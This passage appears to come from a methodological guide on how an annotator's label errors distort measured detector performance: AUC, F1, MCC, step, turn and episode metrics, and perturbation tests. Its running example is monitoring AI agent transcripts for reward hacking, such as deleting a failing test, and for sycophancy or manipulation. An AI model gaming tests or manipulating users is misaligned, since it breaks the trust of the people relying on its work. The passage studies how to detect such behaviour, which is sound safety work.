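The same detector has a much higher apparent AUC on data where the behaviour is common, so evaluators shouldn't compare apparent AUCs from data sets with different base rates. The strict threshold gives an apparent AUC closer to the true one than the original threshold does, although its J is lower. Having people check the 464 flags removes nearly all of the distortion, even though the 30 missed cases are still wrong in the answer key.

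Balancing the test set by randomly selecting equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts leaves the apparent AUC at 0.66, because most of the flagged transcripts are still false positives.

Menon and colleagues also show in their 2015 paper that, among all weighted sums of a detector's miss rate and false alarm rate, only the balanced one has a straight-line relation to its true value under every mixture of label errors. Their result covers test sets with an arbitrary share of flagged cases. In a random sample with class-conditional errors, a few other metrics, such as precision, also keep detectors in the same order.

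The property applies to finished detectors but doesn't fully carry over to training, which usually optimises a smooth substitute for AUC or balanced accuracy. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that with many common substitutes, such as the logistic loss, the best detector for the noisy labels may not be best for the true labels.

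### Noise in the order, and recovering the true AUC

The formula preserves the expected order of the detectors, but a smaller gap is easier to lose in sampling noise. Suppose two detectors have AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90, and their scores are independent once the true label is known. With true labels for 10,000 transcripts, the gap of 0.05 would be roughly 2.8 times its standard error. With the annotator's labels, the expected gap is 0.018, which is about one standard error, so the worse detector would score higher about one time in seven. The evaluator would need around seven times as many transcripts to distinguish the detectors as reliably as with true labels.

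An evaluator who knows p and n can recover the true AUC by reversing the formula:

true AUC = 0.5 + (apparent AUC − 0.5) / (p + n − 1)

An apparent AUC of 0.663 then becomes 0.95 after correction. The stratified audit described earlier provides direct estimates of p and n because it samples flagged and unflagged transcripts separately. But with 37 true cases among 100 reviewed flags, p could be between about 0.28 and 0.47. The corrected AUC is 0.85 if p is 0.47, while a p of 0.28 gives an impossible value above 1. Reviewing the remaining 364 flags would be more useful than correcting the AUC with such a rough estimate. The evaluator could then score the detector against the checked labels, and the correction would make little difference.

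Jain, White and Radivojac give similar formulas for other metrics. For sensitivity, their result is

true sensitivity = (n × apparent sensitivity − (1 − p) × apparent false alarm rate) / (p + n − 1)

For detector A, this correction raises the apparent sensitivity of 34% back to 90%. Because the correction divides by the same small factor, it magnifies errors in the audit in the same way.

### F1 can reverse the order

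Detector B is more cautious than detector A, catching 100 of the 200 true cases and raising 10 false alarms. The table compares the two detectors, still assuming independent errors. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the detector's flags and the labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Metric | A, true | B, true | A, apparent | B, apparent |
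|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| MCC | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 98.9% | 94.7% | 96.0% |

B has the higher true F1, but A has the higher apparent F1, and the gap in apparent F1 is wider. The order reverses because the annotator flags 464 transcripts when there are only 200 true cases. A detector that raises 110 flags therefore seems to miss nearly all of the 464 supposed cases. These are expected values, so more transcripts would not correct the order.

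If people checked the annotator's flags, A's apparent F1 would be 0.56 and B's would be 0.61, so B would again come out ahead.

Detector A has the higher balanced accuracy with either the true labels or the faulty ones. An evaluator who switched from F1 to balanced accuracy because it is more robust to label errors would therefore choose A, even though A has the lower F1 when the labels are correct. The two metrics weight mistakes differently. At a base rate of 2%, detecting one more true case raises balanced accuracy as much as avoiding 49 false alarms.

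Which detector is better depends on what happens to the flags. Detector A finds 80 more true cases than detector B and raises 190 more false alarms, or about 2.4 more false alarms for each extra case. That is probably a good trade if a person reads every flag and a missed case could be serious, but it may not be if each flag shuts down a customer's session.

*Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann and Klar, 2024) shows how strongly F-scores and MCC can favour cautious detectors when positives are rare. Holzmann and Klar simulated two overlapping groups and chose the threshold that maximised each metric. At the threshold with the highest MCC, the detector caught 77% of the positive group when that group made up 30% of the data, but only 32% when it made up 1%. With a version of the F-score that gives extra weight to precision, the share fell from 61% to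 18%. Holzmann and Klar treat this as a defect and propose modified metrics, though someone who can't tolerate many false alarms may want a cautious detector.

For such a user, MCC has an advantage over F1 that follows from the formula Holzmann and Klar give for it. If the detector and the annotator err independently, then

apparent MCC = true MCC × MCC of the annotator

The annotator's MCC against the true labels is 0.55 in the running example. This value is the same for every detector tested on those transcripts, so B still scores higher than A. For a rare behaviour, MCC penalises false alarms more heavily than balanced accuracy does, and the label errors don't reverse the detectors' ranking as they do under F1.

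Accuracy measured against the annotator's labels ranks A and B correctly, but it can misrank other pairs of detectors. Suppose a change to a detector catches 100 more true cases and adds 80 false alarms. The detector now labels 20 more transcripts correctly, so its true accuracy rises. But the annotator agrees with it on 85 of the new true cases and disagrees on 15, a net gain of 70 matches. The new false alarms lose about 75 matches, so the detector appears to get worse. Menon and colleagues point out in the 2015 paper that accuracy ranks detectors correctly when the annotator mislabels both classes at the same rate.

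### When the detector and the annotator make the same mistakes

All of these results assume that the detector's errors are independent of the annotator's. If they are not, even the most robust metrics can be misleading. A detector that copied the annotator's labels exactly would score 1 on every metric, although its true F1 is 0.51 and its true balanced accuracy is 0.91. A perfect detector scored against the same labels would get an F1 of 0.51 and a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

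Partial copying is more realistic. Suppose detector C catches 140 true cases, 40 fewer than A, and raises 200 false alarms, the same number as A. Half of C's false alarms fall on transcripts that the annotator also flagged wrongly, perhaps because both react to any edit of a test file. C's errors on true cases are still independent of the annotator's, as are all of A's errors.

| Metric | A, true | C, true | A, apparent | C, apparent |
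|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| MCC | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

Detector C is worse on every metric when scored against the true labels, but looks better on every metric when scored against the annotator's labels. Its false alarms correlate with the annotator's (phi = 0.40). Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between language models' errors on a different task, so an overlap of this size is plausible when the detector and the annotator are both language models. The risk of an inflated score is greatest when the developer trained the detector on the same annotator's labels.

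The overlap between the model's errors and the annotator's also determines whether a score is too high or too low. In one example from Chavoshi and colleagues, 30% of patients have the disease, the annotator has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the model has 80% for both. If the errors are independent, the model's apparent sensitivity is 68%. If they overlap as little as possible, it is 62%. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 91% by the paper's own definition, well above the true 80%. The paper's illustration gives 81.6% for this case because it divides by the number of patients the model flags instead of the number the annotator flags.

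A small audit can reveal false alarms that a detector shares with the annotator. In the stratified audit, 63 of the 100 reviewed flags were false. If a detector's errors were independent of the annotator's, it should flag these 63 transcripts about as often as any other transcripts without the behaviour. Detector A would then flag one or two of them, and detector C about 21.

Shared misses are harder to spot. In the earlier example, 80% of reward hacks are blatant, and the annotator catches 95% of those but only 45% of the subtle ones, so blatant hacks make up 89% of its correct flags.

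A detector that catches 85% of both kinds of hack has a true sensitivity of 85%, and its measured sensitivity against those correct flags is the same. A second detector catches 98% of blatant hacks and 30% of subtle ones. Its true sensitivity is slightly lower, at 84%, but its measured sensitivity is 91%. The evaluation therefore favours the second detector, which shares the annotator's weakness on subtle hacks, over the first, which would find more of the hacks the annotator misses.

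Having people check the flags would not correct this, because the hacks the annotator missed are in the unflagged group. The audit of 400 unflagged transcripts found only one miss, which is too few to compare the detectors on. To compare them, the evaluator needs true cases from a source that doesn't depend on the annotator, such as hacks that people planted or found through a separate search. Planted hacks may differ from natural ones, so they are better for testing whether a detector misses the same kinds of hacks as the annotator than for estimating its sensitivity in real use.

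### Bounds that do not assume independence

An evaluator who can't justify any assumption about which cases the annotator missed can still calculate how much those misses could change the score. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Researchers usually test such tools against rearrest records, where people who reoffended without being caught are missed detections. In their main analysis, Fogliato and colleagues assume that there are no false arrests, so the labels contain no spurious detections.

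Their bounds on AUC come from two extreme cases. If k people reoffended without being caught, the AUC is lowest when those people have the k lowest scores among everyone with no rearrest, and highest when they have the k highest. To calculate each bound, the evaluator relabels those k people as reoffenders and recalculates the AUC.

The observed AUC for white defendants was about 0.69. If 5% of them had reoffended without being caught, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% had, which would make their reoffending rate equal to the recorded rate for black defendants, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. The rearrest data could not then show whether the tool was almost useless or fairly good.

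The same method works in the running example once people have checked the annotator's flags, which leaves 170 confirmed cases and 30 missed cases among the other transcripts. If a detector's AUC against these labels is 0.95, its true AUC is between about 0.81 and 0.96. This range is narrower than for COMPAS at 12%, but the lower bound is still far below 0.95 because the detector might give all 30 missed cases very low scores.

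In practice, the evaluator wouldn't know that there were exactly 30 misses. The audit that found one miss among 400 unflagged transcripts was also compatible with about 110 misses in the whole collection. With 110 misses, the bounds would widen to about 0.58 and 0.97.

Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme cases may be unlikely, but the observed data alone generally can't rule them out. They also show that if the only label errors are missed cases, apparent precision can never be too high, because relabelling a missed case can only turn a false alarm into a correct flag. Apparent sensitivity is too high unless the detector catches the missed cases at least as often as the labelled ones. Fogliato and colleagues think that is unlikely for risk scores, and it is probably also unlikely for a detector that relies on the same obvious signs as the annotator.

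Extra review can narrow the bounds. If people read the unflagged transcripts that the detector scored highest and find few missed cases, the evaluator can lower the upper bound. The lower bound depends on missed cases with low scores, and finding enough of those takes a large random sample of the unflagged transcripts that the detector scored low.

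## Metrics over steps, turns and episodes

An agent's transcript consists of many steps, such as tool calls and file edits, and a conversation consists of turns. An annotator that labels each step separately can show when a behaviour started and how long it lasted. But the evaluator must then combine the labels into a result for the whole transcript, and some ways of combining them turn a small error rate per step into a large one for the transcript.

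Suppose each of the 10,000 transcripts in the running example has 50 steps. The 200 transcripts with the behaviour each contain one *episode* of it, an unbroken run from step 30 to step 37. The annotator now labels steps, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.99, and its errors are independent of each other. On average, it would report these values:

| Metric | True value | Measured value |
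|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with the behaviour | 0.32% | 1.27% |
| Steps with the behaviour per transcript | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Transcripts where it occurred at least once | 2% | 40.7% |
| Average step of first occurrence | 30 | 23.5 |
| Number of episodes | 200 | about 5,280 |
| Average length of an episode | 8 steps | 1.2 steps |
| Transitions into or out of the behaviour | 400 | about 10,400 |

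### From steps to transcripts

The measured share of steps with the behaviour is a linear function of the true share, as with any simple rate, and the count per transcript is that share times 50. Both measurements are four times their true values here because false flags outnumber correct ones.

The metric "occurred at least once" is far more sensitive to errors. A clean transcript, meaning one without the behaviour, stays unflagged only if the annotator labels all 50 steps correctly, which has a probability of 0.99^50, or 60.5%. The annotator therefore flags 39.5% of clean transcripts at least once and 8.9% at least twice. Of the 4,071 transcripts with at least one flag, only 200 contain the behaviour. To flag only 3% of clean transcripts, the annotator would need a step specificity of 0.9994.

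The false alarm rate also depends on the length of the transcript. With the same annotator, it would be 18% for clean transcripts of 20 steps and 63% for those of 100 steps. A model that takes more steps will therefore appear to misbehave more often, even if the annotator's error rate per step is the same for every model. Length also varies between benchmarks. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tests whether models give in to a user over five turns, while *SPINE* (2026) uses conversations of up to 25 turns. At a per-turn specificity of 0.99, an annotator would wrongly flag 5% of clean five-turn conversations and 22% of clean 25-turn ones.

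*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule of this kind on AI agents. A verifier model scored the run after each step, and the rule flagged the run as failing if the score ever fell below a threshold. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 40% of successful runs flagged 60% of them. Repeated checking may not explain the whole excess, because the verifier's scores were not reliable probabilities.

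Their remedy is to take the worst score from each successful run in a calibration sample and choose the threshold from those scores. This controls the false alarm rate for whole runs, even if errors within a run are related. To keep that rate below 3% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs at least 99 clean transcripts. The method also lowers sensitivity. On HotpotQA, it reduced the false alarm rate to 12%, but the rule then caught only 36% of failing runs, down from 84%. A more elaborate version, which uses the whole sequence of scores so far, caught 78% with a false alarm rate of 31%.

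The step-by-step monitor in *AgentForesight* (2026) wrongly flagged only 4 of 169 safe runs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), by contrast, found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors were on safe runs. That share also depends on how many runs were unsafe.

The share of correct steps can make a weak model look good, even when the step labels are accurate. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. The model that completed the fewest tasks, Qwen3-4B, had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

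### First occurrences

In the example, the behaviour starts at step 30, so there are 29 earlier steps where a spurious flag can appear. At least one appears in 25% of these transcripts, and in those the measured start is about 16 steps too early on average. In another 11%, the measured start is too late because the annotator misses step 30 and flags nothing before it.

The average step of first occurrence over the whole collection is even less informative, because it includes clean transcripts with a spurious flag, which outnumber the real cases by 19 to 1. The measured average would be close to step 23 or 24 no matter where the real episodes began.

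This error is more likely for behaviours that start late. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, only 6% of the failures the judge cited were in the assistant's first reply, and around 60% were in the last two. These positions come from a language model's labels, so some may be wrong.

An annotator that labels single steps accurately may still fail to find the first occurrence of a behaviour. The best of the 20 language models that Fan and colleagues tested labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of runs. The two measures were strongly correlated across models but did not always rank them in the same order. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview labelled more steps correctly than GPT-5.2-Chat (78.3% against 74.8%) but was right about the first error less often (55.0% against 61.1%).

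Coarser labels can be much easier to get right. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in failed multi-agent runs, GPT-4o correctly identified the agent responsible in 59.8% of cases but the step in only 6.9%. An evaluator might trust such labels to identify the agent that caused a failure, but not the step where it happened.

### Episodes and transitions

The probability that the annotator flags all eight steps of an episode is 0.85^8, or 27%. In another 13% of cases it misses steps only at the ends, so the episode is shorter but still in one piece. In the remaining 60% the episode breaks up. Averaged over all cases, an episode becomes 1.7 pieces, each about four steps long, so an evaluator who counts unbroken runs of flags would report almost twice as many episodes at about half their true length. Across the whole collection, one-step spurious episodes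 outnumber these pieces by about 14 to 1, so the average measured length is only 1.2 steps.

Researchers who recognise human activities from sensors have names for these errors. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) distinguishes *insertions* (spurious episodes), *deletions* (missed episodes), *fragmentation* (one episode split into several) and *merging* (several episodes joined into one). An episode can also be too long (*overfill*) or too short (*underfill*). Fragmentation mainly increases the number of episodes, while overfill mainly increases the total time spent in the behaviour.

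Errors in a small share of the labels can make a metric based on them unreliable. *Vision-based Behavioral Recognition of Novelty Preference in Pigs* (2021) used a video model to label when a pig was investigating an object, then calculated the animal's preference for new objects from those intervals. Mislabelling a small fraction of the video could make the calculated preference badly wrong.

Transition counts are sensitive to label errors because each transition depends on two neighbouring labels. One wrong label in the middle of a steady stretch creates two false transitions, one into the wrong state and one out of it. In the example, the labels would show about one transition on average in a clean transcript, which has none, and 4.3 in a transcript with the behaviour, which has two.

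The sycophancy benchmark with five-turn dialogues counts how many times a model reverses its stance, with GPT-4o judging each turn. If a judge mislabels 5% of turns at random, a model that never changed its stance would still appear to reverse it an average of 0.4 times in a five-turn dialogue and 2.3 times in a 25-turn dialogue.

With more than two behaviours, errors can also create sequences that never happened. If an agent goes straight from reading files to editing code, and the annotator mislabels the first edit as "running tests", the data will show a move from reading to testing and another from testing to editing.

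### Matching predicted episodes to true ones

To calculate precision and recall (sensitivity) for episodes, the evaluator has to match predicted episodes to true ones. A common measure of overlap is *intersection over union*, the number of steps in both episodes divided by the number of steps in either. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), which evaluates AI analysis of police video, requires an overlap of at least 0.3. It matches each predicted event to at most one true event, and vice versa, using an algorithm that finds the best set of pairs.

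Researchers who detect epileptic seizures in brain recordings often score detections more leniently. *SzCORE* (2024) counts any overlap as a detection, allows a tolerance window before and after each seizure, and merges events less than 90 seconds apart. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) uses similar rules to test AI agents. Several predictions within one seizure's window add no false positives, and one prediction can count as detecting several seizures.

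The choice of rule can make the same labels look perfect or useless. If the annotator flags every step of the eight-step episode except steps 32 and 35, its labels form three pieces of two steps each, and each piece has an overlap of only 0.25 with the true episode.

| Matching rule | True episodes found | Spurious episodes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap, several pieces can match one episode | 1 of 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
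| Any overlap, one-to-one | 1 of 1 | 2 | 33% | 100% |
| Overlap of at least 0.3, one-to-one | 0 of 1 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Fill one-step gaps, then overlap of at least 0.3, one-to-one | 1 of 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A strict rule makes sense if the evaluator wants to report the number or length of episodes. If people will read the transcript around each flag, any overlap is probably enough. *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017) also describes a compromise that gives partial credit according to how much the two events overlap.

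For behaviours that occur at a single step, a tolerance window replaces the overlap threshold. In *AgentForesight*, 21 of the 28 alarms that came at the wrong step of an unsafe run were off by one step. Some such cases reflect a difference in definition, such as whether an error occurs when the agent makes a wrong assumption or when it acts on that assumption. A window of one step on either side would accept those 21 alarms.

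A wider window also makes a random guess more likely to count as correct. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in agent runs, found the exact step in at most 29.1% of the harder cases and came within five steps in up to 53.4%. A window of five steps either side covers 11 steps, so a random guess in a 50-step transcript would succeed up to 22% of the time, compared with 2% for an exact match. The evaluator should report the score of random guesses for the same window.

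Specificity has no clear meaning for episodes, because a transcript doesn't contain a countable number of "non-episodes". SzCORE omits it for this reason. Youden's J is calculated from specificity, so it is also unavailable for episodes, and evaluators usually report precision, recall and F1. They can add the number of spurious episodes per transcript or per 1,000 steps, as seizure researchers do with false alarms per day.

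When a detector is scored against an annotator's episodes, the episodes the annotator missed and the ones it wrongly added distort different scores. Suppose there are 100 true episodes, and a detector finds 80 of them and also reports 20 that did not happen. Its true precision and recall are both 80%.

- If the annotator misses 20 of the true episodes at random, 16 of the detector's correct detections will look like false alarms. Its apparent precision falls to 64%, while its recall stays at 80% (64 of 80).
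- If the annotator also adds 50 spurious episodes that the detector doesn't report, apparent recall falls to 49% (64 of 130) and precision stays at 64%.

### Evidence from object detection

Computer vision researchers face the same matching problem when they compare predicted object boxes with boxes drawn by people. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four standard image datasets. Several people looked for missing objects, and at least 11 judged each one. An expert check of sampled images found that the original labels had missed between 11.1% (Cityscapes) and 41.5% (KITTI) of visible objects. The new labels still missed 3.8% to 11.6%.

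They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. The scores below are average precision, which summarises a detector's precision over a range of recall levels and has a maximum of 100.

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |

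On COCO, the scores fell mainly because the detectors also missed many of the small objects that the original annotators had missed. These shared errors had made recall look too high. Penquitt and colleagues describe the detectors' ranking as largely stable. Of these three detectors, Grounding DINO stayed first on COCO, while the other two, less than a point apart, swapped places.

The ranking changed much more on KITTI. Grounding DINO, which can search for objects it was not specifically trained on, rose from last of these three to first, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects without labels. The other two had been trained on KITTI's original labels and had probably learned to ignore the same objects as the annotators. Part of the change comes from a difference in definition, because the new labels include objects in regions that the original labels mark as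 "don't care".

Object detection also shows that a popular metric can hide spurious detections. In *Probabilistic Object Detection*, Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) lowered one detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.05. The detector found 5,399 more objects, but its spurious detections rose from 20,444 to 130,009. Its average precision still rose slightly, from 37.4 to 39.0, because the metric ranks detections by confidence and the new spurious ones ranked lowest. An F1 calculated from the same counts would have halved, from 0.60 to 0.30. An evaluator who reports average precision for episodes should therefore also report the number of spurious episodes at the threshold to be used in practice.

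The comparison with images has limits. These datasets mostly had missing boxes, so they provide good evidence about missed episodes but little about spurious ones, which are the larger problem for a rare behaviour. Objects have visible edges, whereas people may disagree about the step at which an agent began to deceive a user. A mistake early in a transcript can also affect how an annotator reads the rest.

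### When errors cluster within a transcript

An annotator's errors may not be independent. If it misunderstands an agent's task, for example, it may wrongly flag many steps of the same transcript. Suppose it still flags 1% of clean steps overall, but does so by flagging half the steps in 2% of clean transcripts and none in the rest. It would then flag only 2% of clean transcripts at least once, compared with 39.5% if the errors were independent. However, nearly all of those transcripts would have 20 or more flags, so requiring two or three flags would not remove them.

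The share of steps wrongly flagged is 1% in both cases, so step-level specificity is the same. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to audit some complete transcripts and count how many clean ones contain at least one flag.

Labels sometimes cluster because of how the evaluator defines them. Fan and colleagues count every step that depends on an earlier error as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. If an annotator following this rule misses a correction, it will mislabel a run of later steps.

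Clustering also makes measurements less precise than they would be with the same number of independent steps. Fifty steps from one transcript usually contain less information than fifty steps from different transcripts, so a *pooled* test that treats all steps as independent will underestimate the standard error.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, examined this problem in 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots, with 11,639 pairs of turns in total. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled each pair for manipulative behaviour by the assistant and for two other properties. Schessl then tested whether 66 metrics, such as how much the meaning of the text changed between turns, were correlated with the labels. Pooled tests gave 81 significant correlations after correction for the large number of tests. Of these, 34 (42%) failed at least one of two stricter tests.

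One of the stricter tests reduces the sample size according to the metric's *autocorrelation*, ρ, which is the correlation between its value at one turn and at the turn before:

effective sample size = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Running totals change little from turn to turn, and their autocorrelation (ρ) was 0.928. With that much correlation, the 11,639 pairs are equivalent to only about 435 independent observations, so the pooled standard error is 5.2 times too small. For the change in meaning between turns, ρ was 0.057 and the effective sample size was 10,394.

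This formula suits the average of a single metric. For a correlation between a metric and a label, how much the pooled standard error is understated depends on the product of their autocorrelations, so the formula is too strict unless the label almost never changes within a conversation. If the label's autocorrelation were 0.5, the pooled standard error for running totals would be too small by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 5.2. With completely random labels, the pooled standard error would be about right, so Schessl's estimate that pooled tests would give false positives about 70% of the time in that case appears to be wrong.

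The other test, a *cluster bootstrap*, draws 202 conversations at random from the original 202, allowing repeats, keeps all the turns of each one and recalculates the correlation. The spread of the results over 2,000 repetitions shows how uncertain the correlation is. This method needs no formula for the dependence between turns, and it works equally well for the average first occurrence, the number of episodes or an episode-level F1.

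Schessl also took the correlations found in 152 of the conversations and tested them on the other 50, which had been held out. Of those that passed both strict tests, 57% held up, compared with 30% of those that passed only the pooled test. Correlations that passed the strict tests were therefore more reliable, but the 42% that failed were not all false. A language model supplied all the labels, and the 42% comes from a single small dataset. The problem is probably common, since Schessl found that 26 of about 30 published studies with turn-level statistics did not correct for dependence.

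Resampling conversations may still give intervals that are too narrow if conversations with the same user resemble each other, and five users are too few to resample users reliably instead. In agent evaluations, developers often run a model several times on each task. The evaluator can then resample tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together. These methods make the interval reflect sampling uncertainty more accurately, but it is still centred on a biased value because they don't remove the bias from label errors.

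### Removing isolated flags, and what it costs

If spurious flags are mostly isolated and real episodes last several steps, the evaluator can require more than one flag before counting a transcript. The table shows how often the annotator in the example would flag a 50-step transcript under different rules, again assuming independent errors.

| Rule | No behaviour | One-step episode | Two-step episode | Eight-step episode |
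|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 flag | 39.5% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| At least 2 flags | 8.9% | 34% | 82% | 100% |
| At least 3 flags | 1.4% | 8% | 30% | 100% |
| 2 flags in a row | 0.5% | 2% | 73% | 100% |
| 3 flags in a row | under 0.01% | under 0.1% | 1% | 95% |

When episodes last eight steps, requiring two flags in a row lowers the measured share of transcripts with the behaviour from 40.7% to about 2.5%, close to the true 2%. But the same rule would almost never detect a one-step episode. An agent can delete a failing test or send a password to the wrong person in a single step, so requiring a minimum duration could exclude some of the most serious cases.

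Seizure researchers can require several positive segments per detection because seizures usually last much longer than the labelled segments. *Adapting Tensor Kernel Machines to Enable Efficient Transfer Learning for Seizure Detection* (2025) counts a detection only if at least 8 of 10 consecutive segments are positive. With a step sensitivity of 0.85, this rule would catch 82% of ten-step episodes but fewer than a third of eight-step ones. *A foundation model with multi-variate parallel attention to generate neuronal activity* (2025) requires 3 positive seconds out of 10. It accepts that this rule misses seizures shorter than 3 seconds and delays reports of others by 3 seconds, because neurologists often disagree about very short events. That reasoning may not apply to an AI agent's actions, since a one-step violation can be clear.

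Filling short gaps between flags reduces fragmentation. If the evaluator fills every one-step gap, the eight-step episode splits into 1.1 pieces on average instead of 1.7, but this also merges real episodes that are one step apart. Dropping short pieces before filling gaps, rather than after, can delete parts of a real episode. With a three-step minimum, for example, it would delete the three two-step pieces above.

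Another option is to replace each label with the majority label among that step and its two neighbours. This raises sensitivity inside a long episode from 0.85 to 0.94 and cuts the spurious detection rate from 1% to 0.03%, but it erases nearly all one-step episodes.

Before comparing any models, the evaluator should choose the minimum duration based on the lengths of episodes that people have labelled. If one model's episodes are typically shorter, this minimum will hide more of its misbehaviour. Reporting the filtered result alongside a count of short episodes that people have checked is safer.

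Smoothing also makes neighbouring values more alike, so pooled tests overstate the strength of the evidence. When Schessl smoothed the strongest single metric, its correlation with the label rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but its autocorrelation also rose, from 0.06 to 0.70. A pooled analysis gave a 95% interval of 0.142 to 0.178 for the smoothed correlation. Adjusting for autocorrelation more than doubled the interval's width, to 0.118 to 0.202.

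## Testing and choosing metrics by adding errors to the labels

Formulas like those in the previous sections exist for only some metrics, and each assumes a particular kind of error. For other metrics, such as the number of episodes left after filtering out short ones, it is often easier to add known errors to a set of labels and recalculate the metric. This perturbation test also lets an evaluator compare how the errors affect several metrics before choosing one.

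### The perturbation test

1. Fix the decision that the metric has to support, such as which of two models to release, and the rule that turns the metric into that decision.
2. Take a set of true labels. These can come from human review. If the behaviour is too rare for that, simulate them, for example by marking 200 of 10,000 transcripts as true cases.
3. Remove labels from true cases and add labels to other transcripts, at the rates found in the audit (15% and 3% in the running example).
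4. Recalculate every candidate metric and the decision that follows from it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. To include sampling noise, redraw the transcripts each time as well.
6. For each metric, record the bias (its average minus the true value), the spread (its standard deviation), how well it preserves the ranking of the models, and how often it leads to the wrong decision.

With a true rate of 2% and 10,000 transcripts, the flagged share would average 4.64%, a bias of 2.64 percentage points. Its spread would be about 0.2 points.

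To see the effect on rankings, suppose five models have true rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and the evaluator has 1,000 transcripts from each. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of rank correlation, is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It would average about 0.80 here, compared with over 0.99 for 10,000 transcripts per model. With 1,000 transcripts per model, an evaluator trying to pick the model that misbehaves least would choose the wrong one in roughly one run in five. With true labels, this would happen in about one run in thirty, so most of those wrong choices come from label errors. The evaluator can get this baseline by running the test once without added errors.

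To account for uncertainty in the audit, the evaluator should draw a new sensitivity value for each run from the audit's estimated range, such as 0.61 to 0.98, instead of always using 0.85.

### Which errors to add

A simple method of adding errors can leave out the ones that matter most. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm that goes through the labelled objects in an image dataset one at a time. With a chosen probability, it deletes the object's label, changes its class or adds an invented object to the image, with equal chances of each. They use the altered labels to train a model that finds label errors.

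The recipe would be a poor way to test a metric of rare behaviour, because it ties the number of spurious labels to the number of real ones. To delete 15% of 200 real labels, it would have to alter 45% of them, and it would add only 30 spurious labels, whereas the annotator in the running example adds 294. The evaluator should instead give each transcript without the behaviour an independent 3% chance of a spurious label.

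Adding errors with the right averages may still not be enough. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which studies agreement between people who label images, criticises existing noise models for often simulating only one kind of error and missing the structure of human mistakes. An evaluator can add structure in several ways:

- **Errors by model.** Suppose the true rates are 2% and 4%, and each model's specificity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.95 and 0.98. If the two values are independent, the worse model will look better in about one run in ten. If the models share the same value, this will almost never happen with 10,000 transcripts from each.
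- **Errors by difficulty.** In the earlier example of blatant and subtle reward hacks, the annotator's sensitivity was 0.85 on one model and 0.65 on the other. If the second model is the worse one, the measured gap falls to 0.84 percentage points. A test that used 0.85 for both models would give 1.64.
- **Errors in clusters.** Suppose the 10,000 transcripts from each model are 20 attempts at each of 500 tasks, and the annotator misreads whole tasks. The average number of spurious flags stays the same, but its standard deviation rises from 17 to about 75. If the annotator misreads different tasks for each model, the order will now be wrong in about 6% of runs. If it misreads the same tasks for both, most of the extra noise will cancel out.

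For step labels, the evaluator can first choose which transcripts the annotator misunderstands and then add most of the errors to those. Concentrating the errors this way matters most for metrics that count a transcript if the behaviour occurs at least once.

### When a metric should move

A metric that barely changes when errors are added may be insensitive to them. *CTest-Metric* (2026) added errors to computer-written reports of CT scans and recalculated several scores. When the reports contained multiple errors, BERTScore, which compares the general meaning of two texts, fell by only 0.02, while GREEN, a score designed for radiology reports, fell by 0.61. BERTScore's stability is a weakness here because the reports had become much worse.

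*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how often a metric gives a lower score to a deliberately worsened output, and how little the score changes when an output is rewritten without changing its quality. A metric that always returned the same score would do perfectly on the second test and fail the first completely. For behaviour labels, the equivalent is to vary the models' true rates of the behaviour as well as the label errors, and check that the decision changes when it should.

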